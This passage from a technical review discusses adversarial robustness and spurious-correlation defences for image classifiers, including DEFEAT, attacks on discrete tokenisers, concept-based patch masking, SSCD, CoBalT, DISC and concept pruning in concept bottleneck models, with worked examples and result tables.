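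The codes probably do not account for most of this lead. In a preliminary comparison, an attack lowered accuracy from 19.44% to 11.21% with ordinary features, and from 17.90% to 12.90% with features rebuilt from codes. The codes therefore raised accuracy by 1.69 points under attack and lowered it by 1.54 points on clean images. Paper Notes reports that the penalty on the text features also improves robustness, and some of the lead may come from training on attacked images. In the same preliminary comparison, rebuilding the image itself from codes, as DNN-GP does, gave only 9.26% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack.

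The second prediction protects clean accuracy, but it also lets an attack change DEFEAT's output without changing the codes. Suppose the prediction from the codes gives the right class 80% and a wrong class 20%, while the attack has pushed the second prediction to 10% and 90%. The averages are 45% and 55%, so DEFEAT picks the wrong class.

### Gradient masking and adapted attacks

According to Paper Notes, part of the idea behind DEFEAT is that rounding removes the continuous gradient an attack would follow. Removing the gradient could raise measured robustness without making the model more robust.

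PGD needs the gradient of the classifier's loss, but the quantiser's derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the gradient gives the attack no direction to follow. An adversarial example may still exist very close to the original input, and an attacker who finds it by other means can fool the model just as easily. Researchers call this gradient masking because the model hides the gradient from the attack's optimiser.

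For example, the waterbird's value of 0.1 gives a code of +1, as would 0.09 or 0.11, so the derivative is zero and PGD has no gradient to follow. But lowering the value by slightly more than 0.1 changes the code, and an attacker who tried a few larger steps in both directions would discover this.

A fair test therefore needs an adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account. For a quantiser, the attacker can use the straight-through estimator from VQ-VAE training, which calculates the gradient as if the quantiser left its input unchanged. The attacker can also target the encoder's unquantised output.

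The evaluation of DEFEAT used 100-step PGD on one version of CLIP. Paper Notes lists robustness to attacks designed for the quantiser as unknown. If PGD got no gradient through the codes, it could attack only the prediction that bypasses them, and the averaging would then have limited the damage. The 36.05% applies only to this attack, and a better one could lower it considerably.

### Attacks on image tokenisers

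*On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence on whether codes provide robustness by themselves. It tests tokenisers, which use an encoder and a codebook, like the first half of a VQ-VAE, to turn an image into a sequence of codes for another model.

Their main attack looks for a small change δ to the image x that moves the encoder's outputs h as far as possible:

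max Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(x + δ) − hᵢ(x)‖², over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The attacker needs access to the encoder, but not to the codebook, the image's label or the model that uses the codes. On Imagenette, a ten-class set of photographs, this attack was often about as effective as one on the entire classifier, except when ε was very small.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also attacked complete models, using the straight-through estimator to pass approximate gradients through the quantiser. FuseLIP combines images and text and uses the TiTok tokeniser. UniTok is a tokeniser whose codes can be compared directly with text, as in CLIP. The results are averages over four datasets for FuseLIP and three for UniTok.

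| Model | Encoder | Clean | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuseLIP | original | 77.3% | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| FuseLIP | adversarially trained | 72.2% | 55.2% | 38.3% |
| UniTok | original | 84.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| UniTok | adversarially trained | 77.8% | 65.1% | 50.1% |

With the original encoders, both models fail almost completely when each pixel value changes by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. They represent the image only as codes, so if quantisation reliably cancelled out small changes, both models should have withstood these.

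Even attacks that failed to change FuseLIP's answer changed 125 or 126 of its 128 codes on average. DeepFool, in contrast, fooled a classifier while changing fewer than two of DNN-GP's 64 codes. The number of changed codes is evidently a poor measure of whether an attack succeeds, perhaps because some codes are nearly interchangeable for the model that uses them.

To make the tokenisers more robust, the group trained their encoders on attacked images and froze everything else, including the codebook. The training loss is the squared distance between the new encoder's output for the attacked image and the original encoder's output for the clean one. After training, the codes were stable under attack and accuracy on attacked images improved greatly, but accuracy on clean images fell by 5 to 6 points. The table shows results for encoders trained with changes of up to 8/255. Training with larger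 changes lowered clean accuracy further, and at 16/255 UniTok did worse than at 12/255 on both clean and attacked images.

This fits the example with two codes. Rounding can remove a small shift in the latent vector, but only the encoder can keep the shift small. DEFEAT also starts from an adversarially trained image encoder, which presumably explains why plain CLIP classified 10.79% of the attacked images correctly rather than none.

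The tests are also relevant to DNN-GP's idea of repairing an attacked image by decoding it. When the attack targeted the label, the image decoded from UniTok's codes stayed close to the original, and the classifier classified it correctly. When the attack instead moved the encoder's output towards that of another image, the decoded image began to resemble the other image, and the classifier misclassified it. Decoding therefore helps against some attacks on a tokeniser, but an attacker who knows about it can target the encoder's output instead.

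### Blurring the most influential concepts

An adversarial patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount, and an attacker can print it as a sticker. In *Concept-Based Masking*, Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues assume that the patch can be anywhere in the image and that the defender doesn't know its size.

Before any attack, the defender collects images that the classifier assigns to each class. A method called CRAFT factorises the network's activations on these images into a small set of concept vectors per class. It then ranks them with Sobol indices, which estimate how much of the variation in the prediction comes from varying each concept. The paper describes the classifier as a black box, but CRAFT requires access to its activations.

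For a new image, the defence looks up the top two concepts for the class the classifier predicts. It maps where each concept is active in the image, blurs the 5% of pixels with the highest activation on each map, and classifies the blurred image. If a patch makes the classifier mistake a church for a golf ball, the hope is that the patch strongly activates the main golf ball concepts, so that the blur covers it. The defence therefore masks pixels and uses the concepts only to choose which ones.

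Mehrotra and colleagues tested this on Imagenette with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. They compared it with PatchCleanser, which covers different parts of the image in turn and combines the resulting predictions. The patch columns include only images on which the attack succeeded, so accuracy without a defence is zero by definition.

| Defence | Clean | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
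| None | 99.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PatchCleanser | 96.9% | 92.2% | 91.2% | 90.3% |
| Masking, 1% of pixels per concept | 99.6% | 61.8% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Masking, 5% of pixels per concept | 97.9% | 94.4% | 96.0% | 95.9% |
| Masking, 10% of pixels per concept | 95.6% | 95.6% | 97.0% | 97.9% |

The default setting does better than PatchCleanser in every column, but the researchers did not run PatchCleanser in its usual form. It needs to know the size of the patch, and to make the comparison fairer, they cut its number of masks from six to three, which may have lowered its accuracy. PatchCleanser can also prove that some predictions are safe from any patch up to a given size, while Concept-Based Masking provides no guarantee.

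The results depend on how much of the image the defence blurs. In the full results, the 1% and 2% settings perform almost identically, as do the 3% and 4% settings, and so on up to 10%. This would happen if each concept map had 7 × 7 cells, the usual size in the last layers of a ResNet-50, and the method rounded up to whole cells. The 5% setting would then blur three cells per concept, or up to 12% of the image for two concepts. That is more than enough area to cover a 3% patch, but not a patch that filled a fifth of the image. The defence doesn't require knowing the patch size in advance, but the tests support this only for small patches.

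### When the most influential concept is the right one

The defence doesn't check whether an image contains a patch, so it also blurs clean images. In those images, the top concepts for the predicted class are likely to be the best evidence for the correct answer.

On Imagenette, accuracy falls only slightly, from 99.8% to 97.9%, although this means about ten times as many errors. Blurring more concepts lowers accuracy further. With 10% of pixels blurred per concept, clean accuracy falls from 97.0% with one concept to 91.2% with five. Mehrotra and colleagues attribute this to the loss of regions relevant to the class.

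Imagenette is also an easy case, because its ten classes include things as different as a church, a parachute and a golf ball. If the defence blurs a church's steeple, the walls and windows still distinguish it from a golf ball. Similar bird species have far fewer other features to tell them apart. In the kingbird experiment, suppressing one feature changed the answer, and a rule that always hides the strongest concept would probably make many such mistakes.

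If the classifier relies on a spurious feature, the rule might happen to hide that feature, but too little evidence may then remain, as in the worked example with the wing and water codes. Running the defence only on suspicious images would protect the clean ones, but it would require a way to detect attacks, which the method is meant to work without.

### Misleading the concepts

Mehrotra and colleagues did not test patches adapted to their defence, but they acknowledge that an attacker who knew about it could design a patch to manipulate the concept activations. For example, a patch might cause the wrong answer mainly through concepts that rank third or lower, so that the defence blurs other parts of the image. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* found that adapted attacks could substantially bypass existing defences, although complex or randomised defences held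 up relatively well. Object detectors locate objects as well as naming them, so this result may not carry over exactly to classifiers.

Attackers can also change a model's concept scores without changing its prediction. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this on concept bottleneck models in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*. Their attack looks for a small change to the image that makes the concept scores as wrong as possible while the predicted label stays the same. It can remove concepts that were present, add ones that were absent, or do both at once. In a medical example, the attack sharply raises the model's score for bone spurs in a knee X-ray but leaves its grade for the severity of the disease unchanged. A doctor who trusted the concept scores might treat a problem the patient doesn't have.

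Models that learned the concepts and the label together were more vulnerable than models that learned the concepts first. Sinha and colleagues suggest that joint training makes the concepts more likely to pick up spurious correlations with the label. An attack on Concept-Based Masking would instead have to keep the wrong label while moving the concept maps away from the patch, but it would exploit the same mismatch between what a concept score measures and what determines the prediction.

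Attackers can also target the vectors that define concepts. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge studied concept directions that a linear classifier learns from example images, such as 40 pictures of stripes. They changed each pixel value in the examples by at most 8 out of 255. In the concept test, stripes then no longer appeared important for recognising zebras, although the network had not changed. They also made "corgi" look important for recognising honeycombs.

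Stripe pictures altered to attack one network also misled the test on two networks with different architectures. Even random noise in the examples changed the scores considerably, so the problem isn't limited to deliberate attacks. The attack requires access to the example images, which a defender may be able to protect. For Concept-Based Masking, the corresponding weak point would be the reference images from which CRAFT learns its concepts.

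In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) found that concept representations learned with a sparse autoencoder are also fragile. They conclude that, without further processing, these features may be unsuitable for monitoring a model.

### SSCD: keeping only relevant concepts

Unlike DEFEAT and Concept-Based Masking, SSCD involves deciding which concepts should count. It defends against semantic attacks, which change something recognisable in the picture that is irrelevant to the correct label, for example by putting a dog in the snow. Such a change can alter most pixels greatly, so a defence that assumes tiny changes offers no protection.

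Nguyen and colleagues use a large language model to list visual concepts that are relevant to the task. A vision-language model then converts the image and the names of the concepts into vectors in the same space. Sparse coding writes the image vector z as a sum of a few concept vectors t and a remainder r:

z = f₁t₁ + f₂t₂ + … + r

A linear classifier predicts the label from the coefficients f alone. Snow isn't on the list of concepts, so it should end up in r, which the classifier never receives. The list thus acts as a mask chosen before seeing the attack.

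This works best if the irrelevant concepts point in different directions from the relevant ones. Suppose "floppy ears" is (1, 0) and snow adds 0.4 to the second coordinate, so a dog with floppy ears in the snow is at (1, 0.4). If "floppy ears" is the only concept on the list, its coefficient is still 1, and the remainder is (0, 0.4). But if the list also includes "white fur", at (0.6, 0.8), the new vector is exactly 0.7 times "floppy ears" plus 0.5 times "white fur". The code now represents the snow partly as white fur, and the classifier may predict a different breed. The penalty that keeps the sum sparse would reduce the 0.5, but it would have to be large to remove it. Nguyen and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for why sparse coding can separate irrelevant concepts from relevant ones. How well this works in practice would depend on how much the concepts' vectors overlap.

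The mask's effect also depends heavily on which concepts are listed. A list for Waterbirds could include bills and webbed feet but leave out lakes, which would give the classifier much less opportunity to use the background. As in Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning, the knowledge of which concepts are relevant comes from outside the training labels. But a language model's description of a husky might well include snow, because the two often appear together in its training text, and the mask would then keep this spurious feature.

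Nguyen and colleagues report that SSCD compares favourably with other methods on ImageNet in accuracy under semantic attacks. In their abstract, they give no figures for this or for clean accuracy, which could suffer if the list leaves out useful concepts. They also don't mention attacks adapted to SSCD there. Such an attack could add a concept that is on the list but belongs to another class. Another could make small pixel changes that move the image vector along a relevant direction, since anything that looks like a relevant concept goes into the coefficients and reaches the classifier.

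## CoBalT: a learned concept dictionary used to rebalance training data

A classifier learns to use the background because background and label go together in its training images. Masking hides the background but doesn't change how often each kind of bird appears in front of it. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (Arefin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoBalT (Concept Balancing Technique), which changes how often each image is drawn during training. CoBalT learns a concept codebook, called a concept dictionary in the paper, and uses it to find images that combine a concept with an unusual label. It doesn't require anyone to label the backgrounds or name the concepts.

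### From pictures to concepts

The first stage starts from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, which turns a picture into a grid of patch vectors. Four learned vectors, known as slots, then divide the patches among themselves. With slot and patch vectors scaled to length 1, the weight of slot n for patch p is

A(n, p) = exp(sₙ · yₚ / τ) / Σₘ exp(sₘ · yₚ / τ)

The weights for one patch add up to 1 across the slots, so a slot can gain weight on a patch only if other slots lose it. If a patch has similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 to two slots and τ is 0.1, the first slot gets 98% of the weight. Each slot then outputs the weighted sum of its patches. In Waterbirds pictures, the slots tend to cover trees, water or parts of the bird.

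The quantiser assigns each slot's output to exactly one code, the nearest, so CoBalT can count how many images of each class contain a given concept. One image can contain up to four concepts.

Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, learn these assignments without labels from different crops of the same picture. The teacher assigns each slot to a single code, while the student gives every code a probability that falls with the code's squared distance from the slot's output. The student's loss is −log of the probability it gives to the teacher's code. Two further losses make the student's slots cover the same patches as the teacher's and keep the slots different from one another.

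Only the student learns by gradient descent. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, which keeps the targets stable. Arefin and colleagues also credit the difference between soft and hard assignment with preventing collapse, in which the network gives every picture the same output.

The codes follow the teacher's slots:

C ← 0.9 C + 0.1 (sum of the slot outputs assigned to C in this batch)

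Taken literally, the formula would make a common concept's code grow with the number of slots assigned to it, until the code no longer resembled any of those slots. The implementation presumably uses the mean of the slots.

### Drawing images by concept

The second stage trains a separate classifier and leaves the dictionary fixed. To fill each place in a batch, the algorithm picks a concept c, with equal probability for each, and then a class y with probability

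p(y | c) = n(c, y)^−λ / Σ n(c, y′)^−λ

where n(c, y) is the number of images of class y that contain concept c. Finally, it picks one of those images at random. Rare concepts come up more often than in ordinary training, and so do rare classes within a concept.

Suppose the dictionary had just two codes, land and water, which matched the Waterbirds backgrounds perfectly. The table shows how often each group would appear.

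| Group | Images | Ordinary training | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 25% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 25% | 42.6% | 48.5% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 25% | 49.2% | 50.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 25% | 7.4% | 1.5% |

Only λ = 0 balances the groups. With λ = 1, the class shares within each concept are swapped. With λ = 2, which the paper uses for Waterbirds, the correlation between bird type and background is reversed and almost perfect. A classifier that called every bird on water a landbird and every bird on land a waterbird would be right on 98.5% of draws.

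This is odd because the stated aim is to balance the classes within each concept. If 1/n were the weight of a single image, λ = 1 would do that, since the weights of n images would add up to 1. The printed algorithm instead gives this weight to the whole class, though the released code may differ.

A real dictionary would also weaken the effect, because many codes don't depend on the background. If a third code, such as "feathers", occurred in every picture, the λ = 2 column would become 2.7%, 32.5%, 34.9% and 30.0%. Landbirds would still appear mostly on water, but waterbirds would be split fairly evenly between the two backgrounds.

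### Results with and without group labels

In the second dataset, CelebA, the task is to classify hair colour as blond or dark, and gender is the spurious feature. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

In the table, "selection" means a method uses group labels on validation images to decide when to stop training or to choose settings. MaskTune hides the parts of the image that a first classifier relied on most. XRM infers groups from a model's errors, JTT gives extra weight to training images that a first model got wrong, and SPARE clusters images early in training. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues proposed along with Waterbirds, concentrates on the group with the highest loss. DFR retrains the last layer on balanced groups.

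| Method | Group labels for | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | nothing | 62.6% | 97.3% | 47.7% | 94.9% |
| MaskTune | nothing | 86.4% | 93.0% | 78.0% | 91.3% |
| XRM | nothing | 86.1% | 90.6% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| CoBalT, selected by average accuracy | nothing | 90.6% | 93.8% | 81.1% | 92.8% |
| CoBalT, selected by inferred groups | nothing | 89.0% | 92.5% | 89.2% | 92.3% |
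| JTT | selection | 83.8% | 89.3% | 81.5% | 88.1% |
| SPARE | selection | 89.8% | 94.2% | 90.3% | 91.1% |
| CoBalT | selection | 90.6% | 93.7% | 87.2% | 92.3% |
| Group DRO | training and selection | 89.9% | 92.0% | 88.9% | 93.9% |
| DFR | training and selection | 91.8% | 93.5% | 87.3% | 90.2% |

CoBalT does about as well without group labels as group DRO does with them. XRM scores 2.6 points higher than CoBalT on CelebA and 2.9 points lower on Waterbirds. On CelebA, CoBalT scored higher when early stopping used its inferred groups (each combination of class and concept) than when it used the true groups. That difference is probably due to chance, so gaps of about two points in this table are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

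The inferred groups seem to matter as much for deciding when to stop training as for the training itself. CoBalT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA is 8 points lower when average accuracy is used to decide when to stop. JTT's worst-group accuracy drops far more without group labels for selection, from 81.5% to 40.6%, which is below ordinary training.

The gains are much smaller on ImageNet-9, at most 1.5 percentage points. This dataset has nine broad classes and test sets with altered backgrounds, and it is the more realistic test because its training set wasn't built around one known correlation. With backgrounds taken from random other images, accuracy rises from 79.2% with ordinary training to 80.1% with CoBalT. It rises from 90.5% to 91.2% with backgrounds from the same class, and from 88.5% to 90.0% with no background. Accuracy on the original images stays at 97.9%. Arefin and colleagues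 report improvements over other methods on all the test sets, but in their own results an earlier method, CIM, reaches 81.1% on random backgrounds.

### How large the dictionary should be

With four slots on CelebA, the size of the dictionary had these effects:

| Accuracy | 4 codes | 8 codes | 12 codes | 16 codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group | 74.4% | 88.3% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| Average | 93.5% | 92.6% | 89.7% | 90.4% |

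Four codes are evidently too few, perhaps because men's and women's faces then share a code. Adding codes beyond eight mostly lowers average accuracy. A user without group labels who chose the size by average accuracy would pick four, which has the lowest worst-group accuracy by 12 points. More slots also lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, which Arefin and colleagues attribute to cutting the image into pieces that are too small.

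The paper doesn't ablate the sampling rule. It sets λ from a measure of how well the clusters are separated and never compares λ = 2 with λ = 1 or 0. So it's hard to tell how much of the gain comes from favouring rare concepts and how much from favouring rare classes within them.

### Discover and Cure: adding the concept to other classes

In an earlier experiment in *Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), reweighting worked less well than the paper's own method, DISC. DISC finds concepts whose influence varies from one part of the training data to another and mixes pictures of them into other classes. For example, if beds are a cue for "cat", DISC adds beds to pictures of dogs.

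DISC takes its concepts from a bank of 224 names in six categories: colour, texture, nature, city, household and others. The image generator Stable Diffusion makes 200 pictures for each name. To turn a name into a direction in the classifier's last hidden layer, DISC fits a linear classifier that separates 150 of those pictures from 150 pictures of other concepts.

DISC also needs parts of the data to compare. It clusters the images within each class, using the features and predictions of an ordinarily trained model, and joins one cluster from each class to form an "environment". For each environment j, it computes Mⱼ, the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights. The product of concept vector v and Mⱼ measures how strongly training on that environment alone would tie the concept to each class. The concept's sensitivity is

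S = variance over j of (v · Mⱼᵀ), for the class it is most strongly tied to

If "bed" scored 0.9 for "cat" in an indoor environment and 0.1 in an outdoor one, its sensitivity would be 0.16. If "whiskers" scored 0.5 and 0.4, its sensitivity would be 0.0025. DISC would treat the bed as spurious, on the assumption that essential features have a similar influence in every environment. This assumption is reasonable but can fail, since the influence of whiskers would also vary if they showed only in close-ups.

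The mixing step blends a training image x with a concept image c and keeps the original label:

x′ = λx + (1 − λ)c

Here λ is a random mixing weight that averages one half. DISC picks concepts with higher sensitivity more often and recalculates the sensitivities in every pass through the data.

The table compares DISC with the best competing method on each dataset and with three reduced versions of DISC. MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs, and FMoW contains satellite images from different world regions. The figures for MetaShift, FMoW and Waterbirds are worst-group accuracy. The figure for ISIC, a set of skin lesion images, is AUROC, the chance that a random melanoma scores higher than a random benign lesion.

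| Method | MetaShift | Waterbirds | FMoW | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.1% | 63.7% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| Best competing method | 66.0% | 90.6% | 35.7% | 45.5% |
| DISC with reweighting, no mixing | 62.5% | 81.4% | 32.0% | 35.9% |
| DISC with random concepts | 64.5% | 85.9% | 32.1% | 49.3% |
| DISC with fixed sensitivities | 68.3% | 86.5% | 31.8% | 47.1% |
| DISC | 73.5% | 88.7% | 36.1% | 55.1% |

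DISC's advantage is clearest on MetaShift. The ISIC result is less impressive than it looks next to the others, because random guessing scores 50% and the test sets reverse the correlations in the training sets. Most of the gain therefore comes from the model no longer being misled by those correlations. On Waterbirds, mixing in random concepts gives 85.9%, so choosing concepts by sensitivity adds less than 3 points. Wu and colleagues also gave the smallest Waterbirds groups extra weight in training, which requires group labels.

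DISC also relies on some human knowledge. For Waterbirds, the researchers used only the colour, texture and nature categories. This left out "bird" and "beak", which are listed under "others", so DISC couldn't wrongly identify a beak as a spurious concept.

The reweighting version comes closest to testing CoBalT's approach, although its formula differs. It gives less weight to images that resemble the sensitive concepts of their class. This hardly helps on MetaShift, where the training images show cats on sofas or beds and dogs near benches or bikes, while the test images show both animals near shelves. The reason is that reweighting can't create combinations missing from the training images, such as a dog on a bed, though mixing can approximate them.

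### What rebalancing can do that masking can't

In the LACMUS section's calculation, random masking left the best classifier's weights unchanged, at 2.20 for the bird and 2.94 for the background, so it still misclassified waterbirds on land. Rebalancing changes the background's weight. If each background appears equally often with each kind of bird, the background predicts the bird correctly half the time, and its weight is ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0. The waterbird on land then scores 2.20 instead of −0.74. Rebalancing also leaves the training pictures intact, and the classifier needs no mask at prediction time.

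The comparison with MaskTune is some evidence for this. MaskTune trains on masked images without group labels, and CoBalT, using inferred groups, beats it by 2.6 points on Waterbirds and 11.2 on CelebA. The two methods differ in other ways, so masking may not explain the whole gap.

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) argue that deleting a spurious concept may not be enough, because the remaining concepts can still carry its information and the model may never have learned the essential features properly. They reweight the training data after the deletion, but warn that training becomes unstable when a few images get very large weights. In the λ = 2 example above, each of the 56 waterbirds on land would be drawn about 43 times in 4,795 draws, while all 3,498 landbirds on land together would be drawn less than once.

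*SAGE* (2026) generates new images for underrepresented clusters to avoid such repetition. Without group labels, it reports worst-group accuracy of 89.5% on Waterbirds, 85.7% on CelebA and 79.1% on MetaShift. The Waterbirds and CelebA results are no better than CoBalT's best from 2024, but the MetaShift result is well above DISC's 73.5%. If both used the same version of MetaShift, this fits the idea that new images help most when the training set lacks counterexamples.

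Rebalancing also has a weakness, because CoBalT treats essential and spurious concepts alike. Suppose 1,000 waterbirds and 10 landbirds share a code for long bills. With λ = 1, the 10 landbirds would make up 99% of the draws for that code, and the classifier would learn not to rely on long bills. The method works best if the codes for essential features occur in only one class, where there is nothing to rebalance, or are too vague to separate the classes.

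### When the dictionary lacks the concept

If no code represents the background, CoBalT can't count how often each bird appears on each background, so it can't balance those combinations. Since its slots cover regions, it would probably also miss spurious features that affect the whole picture, such as lighting or sharpness.

When DISC's concept bank lacks the exact spurious concept, a related one may be good enough. Wu and colleagues removed "sofa" and "bed" from the bank and reran DISC on MetaShift. It picked "fireplace", "bedrooms" and "paisley" instead, and worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Removing "bamboo" and "forest" lowered accuracy on Waterbirds by 0.9 points. In the skin images, where rulers were a spurious cue, DISC picked "stripes" because the bank had no rulers. However, each removal test took only two names from a bank with plenty of near-synonyms, and a learned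 dictionary of eight codes has far fewer possible substitutes.

Detection doesn't have to be exact either. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes a method that flags about twice as many Waterbirds images as the minority groups contain. Giving extra weight to the flagged images still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. According to the paper, extra weight on an ordinary image does little harm, while missing a rare one does more. This result comes from a single run on one dataset.

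CoBalT cannot balance a concept across classes if the concept occurs in only one of them, which *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) calls perfect spurious correlation. For example, if every bed in the training set has a cat on it, CoBalT has no dog images to sample for the code "bed". DISC can still make progress if some cats are elsewhere, because the bed's influence then varies between environments. If every cat is also on a bed, this variation disappears, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the data could then show that the cat is essential and the bed is not.

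### Getting the essential concepts from outside

*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* gets this knowledge from other models. A language model lists concepts for each class, and a segmentation model finds them in the images. The researchers test the list on 30 images per class and drop concepts that appear in fewer than 15% of them. The fine-tuning set has only 1,500 images, three for each of 500 ImageNet classes.

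The method computes a relevance map Φ, which gives each part of the image a value between 0 and 1 for its effect on the prediction. The alignment loss is

L = −0.5 · mean of log Φ (inside the concepts) − 1.2 · mean of log(1 − Φ) (elsewhere)

Ignoring the factors, a background region with a relevance of 0.9 adds 2.30 to the first loss's average, and one with a relevance of 0.1 adds 0.11. A second loss keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones, because accuracy dropped severely without it.

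The paper reports better accuracy on five test sets with unusual objects, viewpoints, drawings or sketches, including for classes absent from the fine-tuning set. It also finds that concept masks work better than outlines of the whole object. But the five test sets have no labelled groups like those in Waterbirds, so they don't show whether the model still relies on a particular cue. The list of concepts may even include that cue, since the researchers count water as useful evidence for "duck". That may be sensible for ImageNet, but Waterbirds tests whether models use water as a shortcut.

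Labelling concepts in medical images takes expert knowledge, which is expensive. Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025) reduce this cost in *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* by making their own concept examples. For diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, they paste patches with lesions onto healthy retinal images to make positive examples. They paste healthy patches to make negative examples, so that signs of pasting don't distinguish the two. They needed 128 such pairs.

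Their method, LCRReg, adds a penalty of 1 − cos(a, â) to the training loss, where a is an activation and â is its projection onto the space spanned by the concept vectors. If the only concept vector is (1, 0), an activation of (3, 4) has a projection of (3, 0), a cosine of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.4. The penalty pushes the network to represent images in terms of the lesions, and the main training set doesn't need lesion labels.

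In tests on five retinal datasets from other sources, average balanced accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, while accuracy on the original source fell from 96.8% to 94.7%. Combining LCRReg with a concept bottleneck model raised the average on the other sources from 59.8% to 61.2%. These gains are small, and because random guessing would score 50%, none of the models would be very useful on the new data.

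LCRReg helped more when the researchers added artificial markers to the training images and swapped them between classes in the test images. But it hardly helped when they tuned it on validation images with the same markers as the training set, because the tuning favoured settings that let the network rely on the markers. They had to reuse the settings from an experiment with coloured shapes instead. Even then, the effect was minimal in ResNet-152, the largest network they mention.

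## Removing a named concept that is correlated with the label

CoBalT and DISC change the training data so that a classifier is less likely to learn a spurious concept. If someone already knows which concept is spurious, they can instead delete it from the trained classifier, which takes less work. Concept bottleneck models seem well suited to this because they predict the label from the scores of named concepts, and a person can remove any of those scores. In practice, deleting a concept has helped some models and badly damaged others.

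### The MetaShift pruning experiment

An early test appears in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022). The method turns a trained image network into a concept bottleneck model without changing the network itself. It learns each concept vector c from a linear classifier, as DISC does, but with only 50 pairs of pictures per concept. An image with latent vector z then gets the concept score

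(z · c) / |c|²

A sparse linear layer predicts the class from these scores. If the image network is CLIP, the text vector for the concept's name can serve as c, so nobody has to collect example pictures.

The MetaShift dataset sorts photographs by what else they show. In one scenario, every training picture of a table also contains a dog, but no test picture of a table does. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared three edits. Pruning sets the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero. Pruning with rescaling also enlarges the remaining positive weights for that class so that they sum to the same total as before. Fine-tuning, included as a reference, trains the model on images from the test distribution, which would not be available in practice.

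The table gives average accuracy over ten such scenarios. The hybrid model adds a second prediction, made directly from the latent vector, to recover accuracy lost by predicting from concepts alone.

| Model | Unedited | Pruned | Pruned and rescaled | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 65.6% | 68.6% | 75.0% | 85.9% |
| Hybrid | 65.7% | 67.2% | 71.3% | 86.1% |

Most of the benefit comes from the rescaling. Pruning alone gains 3 points, and each average has a standard error of about 2.5. The hybrid model gains less, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues expected, because its second prediction can still use the dog.

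They also asked 30 machine learning practitioners and researchers to choose concepts to delete from the ten with the largest weights. The volunteers didn't know the true bias or the model's accuracy. They deleted 3.65 concepts per scenario on average, in about 34 seconds, and raised accuracy on the affected class from 62.0% to 71.9%. Deleting the same number at random lowered it to 60.4%, while a search that used the test data raised it to 74.0%. People can evidently identify a concept that doesn't belong, at least when it is as clearly unrelated to the class as "cat" is to "keyboard".

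### The same edit in Hoeffding concept bottleneck models

In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) repeated the pruning on six MetaShift shifts, with less encouraging results. In one shift, the model has to tell beds from airplanes, cars, cows and keyboards. The training pictures of beds mostly contain cats, while the test pictures of beds contain dogs.

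They compared two models, each with an average of ten concepts per class. One is a sparse linear model like the one from 2022. The other, the Hoeffding concept bottleneck model (HCBM), replaces each weight with a curve:

class score = b + f₁(g₁) + f₂(g₂) + …

Here g is a concept's score, rescaled so that its lowest value in the training data is 0 and its highest is 1, and b is a constant. To find the curves, the method trains gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. It then applies the Hoeffding decomposition, which splits a function into contributions from its inputs. No contribution may contain anything that a simpler one could account for, and under mild conditions this makes the split unique. The method then retrains using only the concepts whose curves vary most. Many of the resulting curves are nearly flat except for a steep rise or fall around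 one score, where the concept becomes recognisable.

| Training → test | Linear | Linear, pruned | HCBM | HCBM, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed with cat → dog | 90.6% | 76.4% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Bed with dog → cat | 91.8% | 77.4% | 90.2% | 88.0% |
| Table with books → cat | 82.4% | 82.4% | 79.2% | 78.6% |
| Table with books → dog | 80.0% | 78.2% | 82.4% | 82.8% |
| Table with cat → dog | 82.2% | 77.2% | 82.2% | 80.2% |
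| Table with dog → cat | 83.2% | 77.2% | 83.6% | 78.0% |
| Average | 85.0% | 78.1% | 84.8% | 83.1% |

Pruning improved accuracy in only one of the twelve cases, by 0.4 points. So it didn't really help HCBM either, though it harmed HCBM much less than the linear model. These figures are averages over five classes, which hides the worst result. In the first row, the linear model's accuracy on beds fell from 78% to zero, while HCBM's fell from 87% to 82%.

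### Why the linear model lost every bed

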